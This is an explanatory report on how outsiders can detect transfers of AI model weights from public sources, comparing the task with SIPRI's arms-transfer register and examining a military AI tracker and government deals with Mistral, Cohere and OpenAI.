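# Detecting transfers of AI model weights from public sources, and what those sources miss

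## What a transfer of model weights is and what traces it leaves

The weights of an AI model are the learned numbers that turn an input, such as a question, into an output. They are stored as computer files, and anyone with a complete copy and enough computing hardware can run the model without the company that built it. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, others install them for a paying customer, and a thief can copy them without consent. Outsiders who want to know which companies and governments hold the most capable models have to rely on public sources, which are any records they can lawfully obtain, such as announcements, tenders, court papers, download counts and news reports. Analysts often call this material "open source", a term that also refers to a kind of software. Public sources reveal some transfers within hours but miss others entirely.

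### The files and the hardware

NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, describes weights as numerical parameters whose values come from training a model on many examples. Nobody can tell what a model can do by reading the file that stores its weights. To produce an answer, software loads the weights into specialised chips and combines them with the user's input in a series of steps.

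For a sense of scale, Kimi K3, a model whose weights the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At four bits (half a byte) each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes. The listing on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, is slightly larger, at 1.56 terabytes in 118 files. The weights are in 96 of those files, most of them about 17 gigabytes. The full set fits on one two-terabyte drive, and it can be sent abroad in about three and a half hours over a connection that carries a full gigabit per second.

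Size also depends on how precisely the developer stores each number. Amazon offers its 1.1-trillion-parameter model Ergo in three versions, and eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo* gives their sizes as 626 gigabytes, 1.17 terabytes and 2.22 terabytes. The same model can therefore take up very different amounts of disk space, which matters to anyone trying to recognise a copy by its size.

Both are open-weight models, which anyone may download. Makers of closed models seldom disclose how large theirs are, so open models have to stand in for the frontier, the highest general capability available at a given date. They are close enough in capability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models about four months behind closed ones. We can only guess whether the closed models are also similar in size.

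A holder needs at least one large server to run Kimi K3. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), published by the developers of vLLM, a program for running models, recommends at least eight NVIDIA B300 or eight AMD MI355X chips, on which the model barely fits, or at least sixteen NVIDIA B200 chips. Moonshot, the model's developer, recommends 64 or more chips for efficient service, according to the cloud company Hyperstack. Ergo needs at least four GB300 chips in its most compact version and at least sixteen chips in its fullest, according to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*.

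In early 2025, the minimum hardware for running Meta's largest open model was also roughly a single server. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) put the price of the chips at about 200,000 dollars for the model's compressed form. A holder of the weights can rent cloud machines instead of buying chips, or store the files until hardware is available.

### Transfer, access and imitation

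A transfer of weights creates a usable copy under the control of a new holder or in a new country. One of Kimi K3's 96 pieces is not usable on its own, and neither is an encrypted copy whose holder lacks the key. A developer that copies its own model to its own servers abroad is transferring the weights, because a different government can then gain access to the machines by law or by force.

Most people who use a frontier model never receive a copy of it. They send text to the developer's servers and get text back, either through a website or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software do the same. Solaiman and colleagues point out that the developer can monitor an API, limit how fast a customer uses it and block a customer at any time, while a model on the customer's own machine is hard or impossible to monitor.

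Moonshot opened Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, to API customers on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. For the twelve days in between, customers could use the model but did not have its weights, so Moonshot could have cut off all access by switching off the API. It lost that ability once others could download the weights.

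Distillation (training one model on another's outputs) also falls outside the definition, because it copies a model's behaviour without transferring its weights.

### Six channels

A channel is the way a transfer happens. It largely determines who knows about the transfer, and therefore what an outsider might find.

| Channel | Who knows of the transfer | Trace it may leave |
|---|---|---|
| Publication: the developer posts the weights for anyone to download | Everyone knows of the release; nobody has a full list of the recipients | Announcement, model page, download count |
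| Leak: someone with access puts restricted weights into public circulation | The leaker, then whoever finds the files | Posted links, takedown requests, press coverage |
| Theft: an intruder or insider takes a copy for private use | The thief, and the developer if it notices | Company disclosure, criminal charges, often nothing |
| Licensed installation: a customer runs a copy on its own machines under contract | The developer and the customer | Press release, tender, contract notice |
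| Classified installation: a government runs a copy on a secret network | Cleared staff on both sides | Contract title, budget line, an official's remark |
| Own move abroad: a company copies its model to a data centre in another country | The company, perhaps the data centre's operator and a licensing office | List of service regions, investment announcement |

The public release of model weights is easy to detect. Moonshot announced the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own X account, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release on 5 November. But every complete download after the release created another holder, and downloaders do not announce their copies.

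The licence makes a few of them visible. Metro Libre reports that a company that sells the model as a service and takes in more than 20 million dollars a year has to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. It also reports that a product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than 20 million dollars in monthly revenue, has to display the model's name. An outsider can see the displayed name but not necessarily the agreement. A ministry that runs the model for its own staff would ordinarily not have to do either.

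One channel can also lead to another. A thief may post the stolen weights, turning the theft into a leak, and a leak that spreads widely enough has much the same effect as publication.

### Why weights are harder to track than weapons

Governments and researchers have long tracked arms across borders, but model weights lack several of the features that make weapons traceable.

Copying model weights leaves the original files in place, so a developer cannot detect a theft by checking what it still holds. A shipment of tanks, by contrast, can be detected this way, because a state that ships twenty tanks has twenty fewer in its inventory.

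Tanks also have to travel by ship or rail, where people count them, while weights can be sent over an ordinary network connection. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a protocol that transfers files between users' computers without a central server that someone could monitor or shut down. According to NTIA, BitTorrent's designers intended to keep any one party from controlling it.

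Photographs also help less with model weights than with weapons. An analyst can tell one fighter aircraft from another by the shape of its wings, but a server looks the same whether it is running Kimi K3 or a weather forecast. Satellite pictures of a data centre show the building and its cooling plant, but not which files are on the disks inside.

A buyer of model weights can pass them on to ten others and keep its own copy, so the original seller cannot detect the transfer by checking whether the weights are gone, as the seller of a missile could by inspecting the buyer's depot. Hugging Face told NTIA that weights can pass privately between two parties, through platforms with or without access controls, or by torrent, so removing a model from a site does not affect copies already downloaded. Recipients can also train the model further on new data, reduce its numerical precision, cut parts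 out or merge it with another model, and a search for files identical to the original will miss the altered version.

Chips are physical and scarce, so chip purchases can narrow down who is able to run a frontier model, but they are weak evidence of who holds one. NTIA observes that large or heavily used models are more likely to depend on commercial data centres, where legal measures such as takedown requests have more effect. A company that serves a copied model to millions of people would be hard to hide. But a laboratory or an intelligence service that wants the model for fifty analysts needs only one server, and the same server can run any other model of the same size.

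### Four faults of a record

Any record of transfers can go wrong in four ways. A transfer can be missing because, for example, an engineer copied a model for a foreign employer and nobody found out. An entry can be late, as when a developer discovers in March that an intruder took a model the previous June and discloses the theft in May. An entry can be wrong if it relies on a newspaper report that a ministry "has" a model when the ministry has bought accounts on the developer's servers. And a report can be too vague to classify, as when a developer and a government announce a partnership without naming the model, the location or the party that will control the machines.

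Even accounts of an open release can be this vague. On the day Moonshot published Kimi K3, vLLM already had speed measurements from sixteen GB300 chips, and its partner company Inferact had already trained a small companion model that works from K3's internal states. Someone outside Moonshot had evidently worked with the model before the public could download it. This was a transfer if Inferact had the files on its own machines, but only access if it worked on machines that Moonshot controlled. The post doesn't specify where Inferact did the work or on what terms.

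Missing and late entries make the number of holders look too low, but a wrong entry can add someone who never held the weights, so a tally of reported transfers is a minimum only if somebody has checked each report.

Two measures describe how complete a record is. The detection probability is the chance that a transfer that took place appears in a given record by a given date. The reporting delay is the time between a transfer and its first public record. The detection probability depends on the reporting delay, because a transfer first reported after two years counts as missed after one year and as detected after three. Any record therefore tends to undercount transfers in its latest months, so finding none for last month is weaker evidence that none took place than finding none for 2023.

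The delay before detection and the probability of detection differ so much between channels that a single average over all transfers would be misleading. When Kimi K3.1 Pro was published, the delay was hours at most and detection was close to certain. For a private copy made from that publication a week later, the probability of detection may be near zero.

### Why the number of holders matters

A developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are public, which is why *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls open release "one-directional". The framework comes from the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, which publishes open models itself and so has no obvious reason to exaggerate the point. NTIA concludes that restrictions work best on models not yet widely released. A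 government considering a restriction therefore has to know whether the model is already publicly available. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

The number of holders matters for misuse because a holder can train the safeguards out of a model, and the developer cannot see it happen. Tse and colleagues argue that for the largest open models this danger comes mainly from well-resourced actors, since running and retraining them takes substantial computing power and skill. But one capable group can strip the safeguards and give the result to others, who then need a server to run it but not the skill to retrain it. On this view, counting holders is less useful than knowing which of them can modify the model and might pass it on.

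Weights also affect one country's lead over another. Mozilla's four-month gap is between open and closed models from any country, but it can serve as a baseline. Any organisation with a suitable server can download a model about four months behind the best, so a secret copy of the best closed model gains its holder roughly four months, and more in fields where open models lag further, such as cybersecurity. Moonshot says that it removed cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse, and by its own figures the published version solves 81 per cent of the problems on a hard test, against 90.5 per cent for the unrestricted one. A stolen copy of the unrestricted version would be more valuable to an intelligence service, but a record that gave only the model's name would not show which version had been transferred. Even a successful theft closes a lead only temporarily,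 because the thief does not also gain the staff who could build the next model.

Governments have to act on such questions before the evidence is complete. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the "evidence dilemma", because early action can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave a society exposed. Reporting delays make the dilemma worse, because a thief may have had the model for a year by the time the theft becomes public. Delays also affect forecasting. If a question about whether a country will obtain a given model resolves on press reports, forecasters are predicting whether the press will report a transfer, even though the country may already have the weights.

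## The SIPRI arms register: how transfers are recorded from public sources

The independent Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) has recorded arms transfers from public sources since the late 1960s. Its free Arms Transfers Database covers transfers since 1950. *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (George, Djokic et al., 2026) uses the database to identify 66 states that supplied major arms in 2021–25, and 162 states and four armed groups that received them. Anyone building a register of model weight transfers would face problems that SIPRI's staff have worked on for decades, such as how much evidence to require and what to do when reports disagree.

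### What enters the register

Each entry describes one deal between a supplier and a recipient. According to SIPRI's *Sources and methods*, staff enter a deal only once they have verified reliable information that the buyer has placed an order or that deliveries have begun. They do not enter one if a ministry has only shown interest in a weapon or shortlisted it.

Each entry gives the number ordered, the type of weapon, the year of the order, the years of delivery and the number delivered, with space for comments on, for example, price or aid. Brackets mark an uncertain number or year. If staff can establish that a delivery took place but not who sent or received it, they record the supplier or recipient as "unknown".

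Most of the register's information comes from military trade journals, newspapers and government publications, and some from company reports, budget documents and blogs. In SIPRI's *Arms, Transparency and Security in South-East Asia* (1997), Siemon Wezeman of the arms transfers project put the number of publications at about 200. He wrote that, as a general rule, at least three sources must describe a transfer or, where reports contradict each other badly, at least a few must be consistent. Staff avoid confidential information whose origin they cannot reveal, so anyone can trace a figure to its source. They cannot read everything, and Wezeman lists money, staff time and languages among the reasons the register is incomplete.

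SIPRI staff estimate some of the details that public sources omit. For example, reports of a warship's sale often don't mention its missiles, so staff assume that the ship carries the missiles listed in a standard reference work unless they have evidence that these were removed. SIPRI's *Sources and methods for arms transfers data*, which accompanied the figures for 2001, describes the estimates as conservatively low and adds that they may well be too low.

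SIPRI staff revise the figures for every year back to 1950 as new information appears, so a reader cannot build a series by joining figures from old yearbooks. The entry rules have also changed. SIPRI's older *Coverage* page included weapons delivered illegally, without the authorisation of the supplier's or recipient's government, but the current rules exclude them.

The database covers only what SIPRI calls major weapons: aircraft, ships, armoured vehicles, guided missiles, artillery of at least 100 millimetres calibre and a few other groups. It leaves out most small arms, ammunition, repair services and transfers of technology. SIPRI explains that public information is inadequate for tracking all military equipment. Coverage therefore depends on what outsiders can see, regardless of how many people each type of weapon kills.

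### A Thai aircraft order, report by report

SIPRI's 1997 book lists twenty press reports that its staff used to follow Thailand's purchase of light combat aircraft. In December 1990, *Armed Forces International* reported that the Thai military was interested in the American A-10 and had also considered the Tornado, the Hawk and the AMX. By September 1991, the AMX, an Italian-Brazilian attack aircraft, was the leading candidate. One newsletter reported a proposal for 38, while a magazine reported 36. In November, *Flight International* reported that the military had selected 38 and might sign a contract within a month.

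In February 1992, however, *Jane's Defence Weekly* still described the AMX and the Hawk as competitors. Two weeks later another journal reported that parliament had authorised the purchase of 36 L-39s, a Czechoslovak jet that none of the earlier reports had mentioned. Three publications reported an order between 2 and 11 April, although another April report in *Jane's* described it as not yet finalised. In May a magazine gave the number as 26 and called the aircraft the L-36.

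In September 1992, *Military Technology* reported that the final contract had been signed. In March 1994, *Jane's* reported that four of the aircraft were in production. In April 1995, *Asia Defence Journal* reported the delivery of 36, more than four years after the first report of Thai interest.

Three publications had named the AMX as the military's choice in the autumn of 1991, so a rule that only counted sources could have included the sale in the register. SIPRI left it out because none of them had reported an order. A less careful book chapter, published in 1995, still mentioned a Thai order for 38 AMX aircraft, and it listed missile boats in the Philippine navy that their Spanish builder never delivered.

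The April reports show a weakness in counting sources. Three publications reported the same order within ten days, but they may all have relied on the same official. Wezeman warns that trade publications seldom identify their sources, so a researcher often cannot tell whether matching reports are independent or come from a single source.

Cambodia's purchase of the same type of aircraft shows what a finished entry looks like. The 1997 register lists the Czech Republic as the supplier and records that six aircraft were ordered in 1994, with the year in brackets because it is uncertain, and that six were delivered in 1996. A comment adds that the aircraft came from the Czech air force and that the deal was worth 3.6 million dollars, including refurbishment and training in Israel.

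### The trend-indicator value

SIPRI gives every type of weapon a trend-indicator value (TIV), a common unit for the volume of military resources transferred. A simple count of items would measure the arms trade poorly, because a frigate and a guided missile would each count as one. Staff start from a core set of weapons with known unit production costs. They value other weapons by comparing their size, performance, electronics and year of production with those of a similar core weapon.

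SIPRI values a new F-15 Advanced Eagle fighter at 75 million TIV, so the six that the United States delivered to Qatar in 2025 count as 450 million. A used weapon counts for 40 per cent of a new one, or 66 per cent if the supplier has significantly refurbished it. A new Rafale fighter is worth 55 million, so the four used ones that France delivered to Croatia in 2025 count as 22 million each, or 88 million in total.

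The TIV is based on production costs and is not a price. Many deals have no reliable price, as SIPRI explained in its notes on the 2001 data. A published price usually covers the whole deal, including spare parts, training and ammunition, and the details of loans and discounts usually stay private. If transfers were measured by price, an aircraft given as aid would count as zero, although it adds as much to the recipient's equipment as a purchased one. The TIV does not measure how well the recipient's forces can use the weapon. Because deliveries vary so much from year to year, SIPRI compares five-year periods.

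### What governments report and what SIPRI misses

Governments also report arms transfers to the UN Register of Conventional Arms, which the General Assembly established in 1991. Each year the UN asks member states for their imports and exports in seven categories, from battle tanks to missiles. Reporting is voluntary, according to *Transparency in Armaments in South East Asia* (Wezeman, George and Wezeman, 2024). A government need only give the number of items in each category and the country that sent or received them. Many reports arrive after the 31 May deadline.

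Participation has fallen a long way. Nine of the eleven South-East Asian states reported for 2002, but only Singapore did so for each year from 2017 to 2020. An average of 28 per cent of UN members reported for 2012 to 2021. Many governments have given no public reason. Experts have suggested as reasons staff turnover, too many other obligations and a lack of interest in a register that does not address a country's most urgent security needs.

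A government with no transfers should file an empty "nil" report, as Viet Nam did for 16 of the 23 years it reported, but Wezeman and colleagues find that many states seem not to. When a report is missing, an outsider cannot tell whether the state had no transfers or failed to report them, for example because the official who used to fill in the form moved to another department.

Although participation is low, UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, estimates that the register captures around 90 per cent of the volume of the global arms trade. This is possible because the largest exporters report fairly consistently, and their reports cover deliveries to buyers that report nothing. Exports are also concentrated, with five states accounting for 70 per cent of them in 2021–25, according to George and colleagues. But when both sides of a deal report it, their numbers do not always match, partly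 because officials interpret the categories differently.

The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 requires its parties to report annually but lets them withhold their reports from the public. Wezeman and colleagues count 69 states that had reported for 2022, 19 of which withheld their reports. The Stimson Center (2025), an American research organisation, could therefore describe the contents of only the public reports.

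National export reports are hard to compare. SIPRI's overview of the financial value of the arms trade notes that governments have no agreed definition of arms and that some report licences while others report customs data. The United Kingdom and the United States publish the value of licences and agreements but not of deliveries, and China publishes no totals. When SIPRI has only a licence figure, it counts half of it as delivered, a fraction it took from states that had published both licence and delivery figures. A licence is therefore weak evidence of how much a buyer will receive.

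SIPRI's *Arms Watch* (1993) provides the most direct measurement of the gaps in SIPRI's data, comparing its figures for 1992 with the first government reports to the UN. According to SIPRI's 1997 book, the institute had recorded one-third as many armoured vehicles and artillery systems as governments reported. The two registers use different definitions, which may account for part of the gap, and later revisions may have closed some of it. Taken at face value, though, the comparison implies that SIPRI detected about one in three of these weapons within a year or so of delivery.

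The gap was smaller for weapons that are hard to hide. Ships sail in international waters with identification numbers painted on their hulls, and aviation magazines publish a lot of detail for enthusiasts. But towed guns below 152 millimetres are difficult to track, and SIPRI's missile figures tend to be too low. Wezeman and his co-authors argued in 2024 that the numbers and types of major arms traded seldom stay secret for long. That may well be right for most ships and fighters, but the 1992 comparison is a reason to be cautious about applying it to smaller equipment.

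How easily a transfer can be traced also depends on the countries involved. In 1997 Wezeman wrote that information on Africa was extremely hard to find, and he named China, Myanmar, North Korea and Viet Nam as the most difficult cases in Asia. Information on Africa is still incomplete. George and colleagues recorded four artillery pieces and at least one air defence system that unknown suppliers delivered to the Rapid Support Forces, one side in Sudan's civil war. They also suspect that their figures for Algeria are too low, because its government is often secretive and several reports of Russian deals remain unverified.

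Governments can stop publishing information about arms exports that they used to disclose. Secrecy around American arms exports to Ukraine increased notably in 2025, which made it difficult for George and colleagues to find reliable estimates. They still concluded from public information that American military aid had fallen that year. When recorded deliveries fall under these conditions, the cause could be fewer deliveries, less disclosure or both.

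### How well the method would work for model weights

SIPRI's entry rules, applied unchanged, would exclude most transfers of weights. The recipient must be an armed force, paramilitary force or intelligence agency of another state, or else a rebel force or an international organisation. This would exclude an American developer installing a model on a classified American network, or a company copying its model to its own data centre abroad. Theft and leaks would be excluded because the supplier must transfer the weapon voluntarily, and publication would be excluded because it has no particular recipient. That leaves licensed or classified installations for foreign militaries and intelligence services, except trial installations, because SIPRI excludes weapons supplied for evaluation.

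Even if a compiler wrote wider rules, some of the register's columns would be hard to fill for models. The register records that Thailand received 36 aircraft, but a similar count would be of little use for a model, because a ministry that receives one copy can make fifty more the same afternoon. It would be better to make one entry for each holder of each version, however many copies the holder makes. The compiler would also have to drop the TIV's discount for used weapons, since a copied file runs as well as the original.

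Deliveries are harder to record. SIPRI's coverage is worst for small equipment that few people see, and weights are even harder to see in transit. SIPRI can estimate missile transfers from the ships that carry them because reference books list the missiles for each class of ship. Servers aren't tied to particular models in this way, although a similar estimate might be justified for a product that a vendor always sells with the same model.

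In a March 2026 paper on export controls for AI, Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI points out that models almost always cross borders as intangible transfers, which are much less visible than shipments of goods, even to the national authorities that license exports. To detect and prove a violation, officials may need specialised audits that use digital forensics. Some companies and researchers may not realise that they are exporters.

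Brockmann adds that software in the public domain is generally exempt from controls, so an exporter of published weights would often have no reason to apply for a licence. Where controls do apply, the paperwork may be confidential, as it is when the US Commerce Department licenses models. Anyone compiling a record of weight transfers would therefore lack much of the official reporting that supports the arms registers.

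The list of makers carries over to model weights better than any other part of SIPRI's method. Few companies can train a frontier model, just as a few states export most of the world's major arms, so a researcher can follow each company's announcements. This helps with publications and announced installations, but is less useful once a model has spread, because anyone with a copy can become a supplier.

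SIPRI can follow second-hand weapons from one owner to the next. Its South-East Asian register lists ships that belonged to the South Vietnamese navy, returned to the United States and then went to the Philippines. The seller of an AI model keeps a copy, so anyone compiling a similar register of model transfers would have to find every recipient separately.

Weapons also stay in service long enough for researchers to correct their mistakes. A frigate that SIPRI misses in its first year may still be sailing twenty years later, and staff can then add it to the right year. Model files do not wear out, but a model stays near the frontier only briefly. Kimi K3, for example, had a successor within months. SIPRI released its data for 2025 on 9 March 2026, about fourteen months after any delivery made in January 2025. A register of weights on the same schedule could be accurate and still record a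 transfer only after the model had lost much of its value to the holder.

### Strict and loose entry rules

A strict entry rule keeps out false reports, such as the Thai AMX order. False entries are harmful because later authors repeat them, and a government might respond to a weapon that its neighbour never bought. A strict register can also serve as a minimum count.

A strict rule for recording transfers undercounts them, mostly those that receive little coverage. Suppose that five journals independently decide whether to report a transfer, and the register requires at least three reports. If each journal has a 90 per cent chance of reporting the sale of a warship, the register will record the sale 99 per cent of the time. If each has only a 10 per cent chance of reporting an obscure transfer, the register will record it less than 1 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent if one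 report were enough. The strict rule therefore excludes nearly all the obscure transfers, which makes the trade look more open than it is.

A single-report rule would let in false stories just as readily. If each journal also has a 10 per cent chance of printing a particular rumour, the rumour enters the register 41 per cent of the time. Journals that copy one another add to the problem under either rule, because two repetitions can make one mistaken article look like three sources.

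SIPRI avoids some of this dilemma by recording doubt in the entry. Its 1997 register lists Soviet T-54 tanks as delivered to Laos in 1975, with a comment that their status and designation are uncertain and that they could have been PT-76 tanks. George and colleagues also publish a separate table of weapons on order or preselected for future orders, including 936 American combat aircraft, without counting them as deliveries. Readers can then choose how much uncertainty to accept, provided they keep the brackets and comments when they add up the numbers.

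A compiler of weight transfers has a stronger reason to use such grades, because many cases will never have three independent reports. A developer may be the only public source for the theft of its own model, and a single contract notice may be the only trace of an installation. That notice could still be better evidence than three articles quoting the same unnamed official. The Global Military AI Tracker, which records military AI deals, faces the same problem. For weights, it would make more sense to set the threshold by how a source could know about the transfer than by how many sources mention it, and to list weaker reports separately.

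## The Global Military AI Tracker: announced and unannounced deals

SIPRI's arms register has no category for AI models. The *Global Military AI Tracker* (2026), a free website, is closer to what someone tracking weight transfers would need. It lists military AI contracts, infrastructure, suppliers and strategies in 73 countries, but not the United States or China. It draws its deals from official press releases, government announcements, defence journalism and think-tank research from 2024 to 2026.

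On 9 June 2026 the site tracked 73 countries. It listed documented military AI activity in all of them and a relevant strategy or policy in 54. Each country has a row with its defence budget, its troop numbers and four columns on AI. A transfer of frontier weights would most likely appear in the column for foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as language models. The other three columns cover domestic programmes, official strategies, and foreign suppliers of task-specific systems such as targeting software. Readers can click on a company's name for details of the deal.

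The tracker's site does not say who runs it, and their identity does not appear to be public. MacKenzie's *ARI releases new map tool to track global AI defense policies* introduced a similar map with a named operator, the American advocacy group ARI, which promised to update it quarterly. That map covers 45 countries' rules on military AI rather than their purchases, so it cannot confirm the tracker's entries.

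The tracker's compilers are anonymous, so a reader cannot tell whether they have a commercial interest in the companies they list, or ask them why they included a deal. An entry may still be accurate, but it is best used as a lead to the press release or article behind it.

### What counts as a partnership

The tracker counts a developer as having a military partnership with a country if the developer's technology is "deployed to, contracted by, or credibly positioned for use by" that country's armed forces, defence ministry, intelligence services or defence contractors.

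None of these conditions requires weights to move. A ministry can deploy a developer's technology through the developer's servers, or sign a contract and cancel it before anything is installed. The "credibly positioned" condition does not require a contract, and the site gives no criteria for credibility. Defence contractors also count, so a shipbuilder whose engineers use a chatbot to search repair manuals could put its country in the column.

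A loose definition gives readers early signs of which developers are entering the defence market, but those who want to know which governments hold copies of a model need to sort the entries again.

*Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a SIPRI report (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), covers AI for planning and conducting operations but excludes support work such as logistics and personnel management. A model that helps a navy schedule ship repairs would fit the tracker's definition of military AI but fall outside the report's scope. Two people counting deals from the same press release could therefore reach different totals.

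### Why every listed country shows activity

All 73 countries in the tracker have military AI activity, but this doesn't show that military AI has spread to every country, because documented defence AI activity is one of the grounds for including a country. Countries can also be included because they rank in or near the top 50 by military spending or troop numbers, or because academics class them as middle powers.

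Suppose that 60 of the 73 countries qualified by size or status and the other 13 only by their activity. Those 13 would raise the share of active countries regardless of activity elsewhere. The total shows that the compilers also found some activity in each of the 60, but they count even a domestic drone programme, although they hedge such cases in the details.

The tracker covers fewer than 40 per cent of the 191 UN member states other than the United States and China. For the other 120 or so, readers cannot tell whether the compilers searched and found nothing or did not search.

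Trends are hard to interpret for the same reason. If the compilers find one article about a drone project in an unlisted country, the counts of tracked and active countries both rise by one. If a later edition lists 80 active countries, seven more armies may have adopted AI, or the compilers may have found more articles about projects that already existed.

### A French contract, from radio interview to reported use

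The agreement between Mistral AI and the French armed forces ministry is one of the better documented deals outside the United States and China. Chatham House (2026), a London research institute, finds that governments are starting to prioritise "sovereign AI" and closer partnerships with their own technology companies, and the Mistral agreement fits this pattern.

In January 2025 Sébastien Lecornu, then France's armed forces minister, said on the radio station France Culture that the ministry intended to use Mistral's products, according to LeMagIT's *Le ministère des Armées officialise son accord-cadre avec Mistral AI* (2026). In March the ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, signed a memorandum with the company. The ministry described the memorandum's purpose as a "rapprochement stratégique" (a closer strategic relationship).

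The French defence ministry and Mistral AI signed a framework agreement on 16 December 2025, and the ministry announced it 23 days later, on 8 January 2026. The three-year agreement covers the use of Mistral's models, software and services by all the armed forces, the ministry's departments, and three public bodies that work on atomic energy, aerospace research and naval hydrography. Its value is undisclosed, according to the magazine *L'Usine Nouvelle*, as cited in The Insider's *Минобороны Франции заключило трехлетний контракт с ИИ-стартапом Mistral AI*.

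Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making* (2026) describes a framework agreement, which sets the terms on which the ministry can obtain Mistral's products. A compiler who relied on the word "deploys" in the headline would have recorded a delivery that the article did not establish.

Mistral's statement about where the models would run is also ambiguous. CNA's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026) quotes the company as promising deployment on "France's own infrastructure", which suggests state-owned machines. LeMagIT quotes the French as "infrastructures françaises" (French infrastructure), which could include a commercial data centre in France. If Mistral ran the models in its own French data centre, no transfer would have taken place.

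The ministry has suitable machines. AASSDN's *Innovation AMIAD une agence clé pour l'IA de défense* reports that the ministry opened a classified supercomputer in Suresnes, near Paris, in September 2025 for its most sensitive data. Mistral also said it would train its models further on defence data, which the ministry might be reluctant to send to a company's servers.

In April, Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026) listed research themes such as robotics and embedded systems. In October, Thierry's *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »* (2026) reported more practical uses: drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and running Pendragon, a unit of military robots. These uses and the promise of French hosting make it likely that the ministry holds a copy of at least one Mistral model. They do not prove it, because an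 office can draft contracts just as easily with a model on a remote server.

When a database would record the deal depends on its entry rule. SIPRI, which waits for an order or a delivery, would have entered a comparable arms deal after the announcement in January 2026. The tracker's wording might have allowed an entry a year earlier, based on Lecornu's interview.

### Six government deals compared

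Readers can ask the same questions about other deals: whether the parties signed a contract, which model it covers, who controls the machines and whether anyone has reported a delivery.

Luxembourg's army signed a memorandum with Mistral at the Paris Air Show in June 2025. LeMagIT reports that the partnership covers two contracts worth 44 million euros over five years, but it does not report what Mistral will install or where.

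The French civil service has tested Mistral's models too. The Ministère de l'Économie's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025) is an agreement between two government offices about a trial due to run until June 2026. It names the model, Mistral Medium, and describes Mistral's models as proprietary, so the state could not simply have downloaded them. The trial could have used a copy on government machines or access to Mistral's servers.

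Canada's main developer of language models is Cohere, a Toronto company that sells to businesses and governments. In October 2026 the defence company Thales announced that the Royal Canadian Navy's AI project with Cohere would go ahead under a task order to Thales's Canadian subsidiary. The project is about maintaining Arctic patrol vessels and support ships. Cohere's products can run in public clouds, private environments or customers' own buildings, so its involvement alone does not show who will hold the model weights.

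Cohere's agreement with the government of Québec is less definite. *Cohere signs exploratory AI agreement with Québec government* (McLauchlan, 2026) describes a memorandum under which the company will explore uses of AI in the public service.

OpenAI is a partner in Stargate UAE, a very large data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Chatham House presents the project as an example of a country's dependence on American technology. OpenAI could store its weights there without giving the Emirati government a copy. That would still be a transfer, but the partnership does not show that OpenAI has sent the weights there.

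| Deal | Contract or memorandum | Model version | Whose hardware | Evidence of delivery | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral and the French armed forces | Framework contract | Unnamed in the announcements | In France, operator unclear | Reported uses | CNA, LeMagIT, Thierry |
| Mistral and Luxembourg's army | Memorandum covering two contracts | Unclear | Unclear | None | LeMagIT |
| Mistral and the French civil service | Agreement for a trial | Mistral Medium | Unclear | Trial planned until June 2026 | Ministère de l'Économie |
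| Cohere and the Royal Canadian Navy | Task order to Thales Canada | Unclear | Unclear | Order placed, installation unclear | Thales |
| Cohere and Québec | Exploratory memorandum | Unclear | Unclear | None | McLauchlan |
| OpenAI and the United Arab Emirates | Partnership to build a data centre | Unclear | Data centre in the Emirates | None for weights | Chatham House |

This evidence does not establish a transfer in any of the six deals, though the French military contract makes one likely. The French, Luxembourg and Canadian navy deals would all meet the tracker's definition of a military partnership, so a reader who treated partnerships as transfers would count at least three transfers. The six deals are well-publicised cases, not a random sample, so they cannot show how often announcements lead to a transfer.

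The clearest transfer to the French military did not require a deal with a developer. In December 2024 the armed forces ministry opened GenIAl, a platform with a chatbot and tools for translation and summaries, which had more than 100,000 users by the end of 2025. LeMagIT reports that it runs on the ministry's own infrastructure, using open-weight models that staff regularly replace. The ministry therefore holds copies of several models, which LeMagIT does not name. A search limited to contracts with developers would miss these transfers.

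When Mistral and the ministry announced their framework agreement, they did not say whether the GenIAl platform would include Mistral's proprietary models. GenIAl's user figures are therefore not evidence that the ministry had installed those models.

### Deals announced before there is anything to deliver

Some announcements concern products for a customer that has not decided to buy. ThyssenKrupp Marine Systems (TKMS), a German shipbuilder, wanted to sell Canada up to 12 submarines. BetaKit's *Cohere partners with German submarine maker in bid to get its AI into Canada's fleet* reports that TKMS and Cohere agreed to explore using language models on board, for example to manage information and support decisions. The planned work was research, prototypes and evaluation.

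Cohere also made an agreement with Hanwha Ocean, the South Korean company competing for the same contract. According to BetaKit's *Cohere teams up with Swedish defence firm Saab on AI for surveillance jets*, the Canadian government had indicated that it wanted only one supplier, so at least one of the two partnerships would not put a model aboard a new Canadian submarine. Before the decision, both could look equally credible to someone compiling a tracker.

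The same article covers a memorandum between Cohere and the Swedish company Saab to explore adding AI to Saab's GlobalEye surveillance aircraft. Saab was trying to sell the aircraft to Canada and described the agreement as "directly connected" to that opportunity. A Canadian AI supplier can make a foreign bid more attractive to the Canadian government, so the bidder has a reason to announce the partnership early. If Canada buys a different aircraft, the work may go to another GlobalEye customer or end with a prototype.

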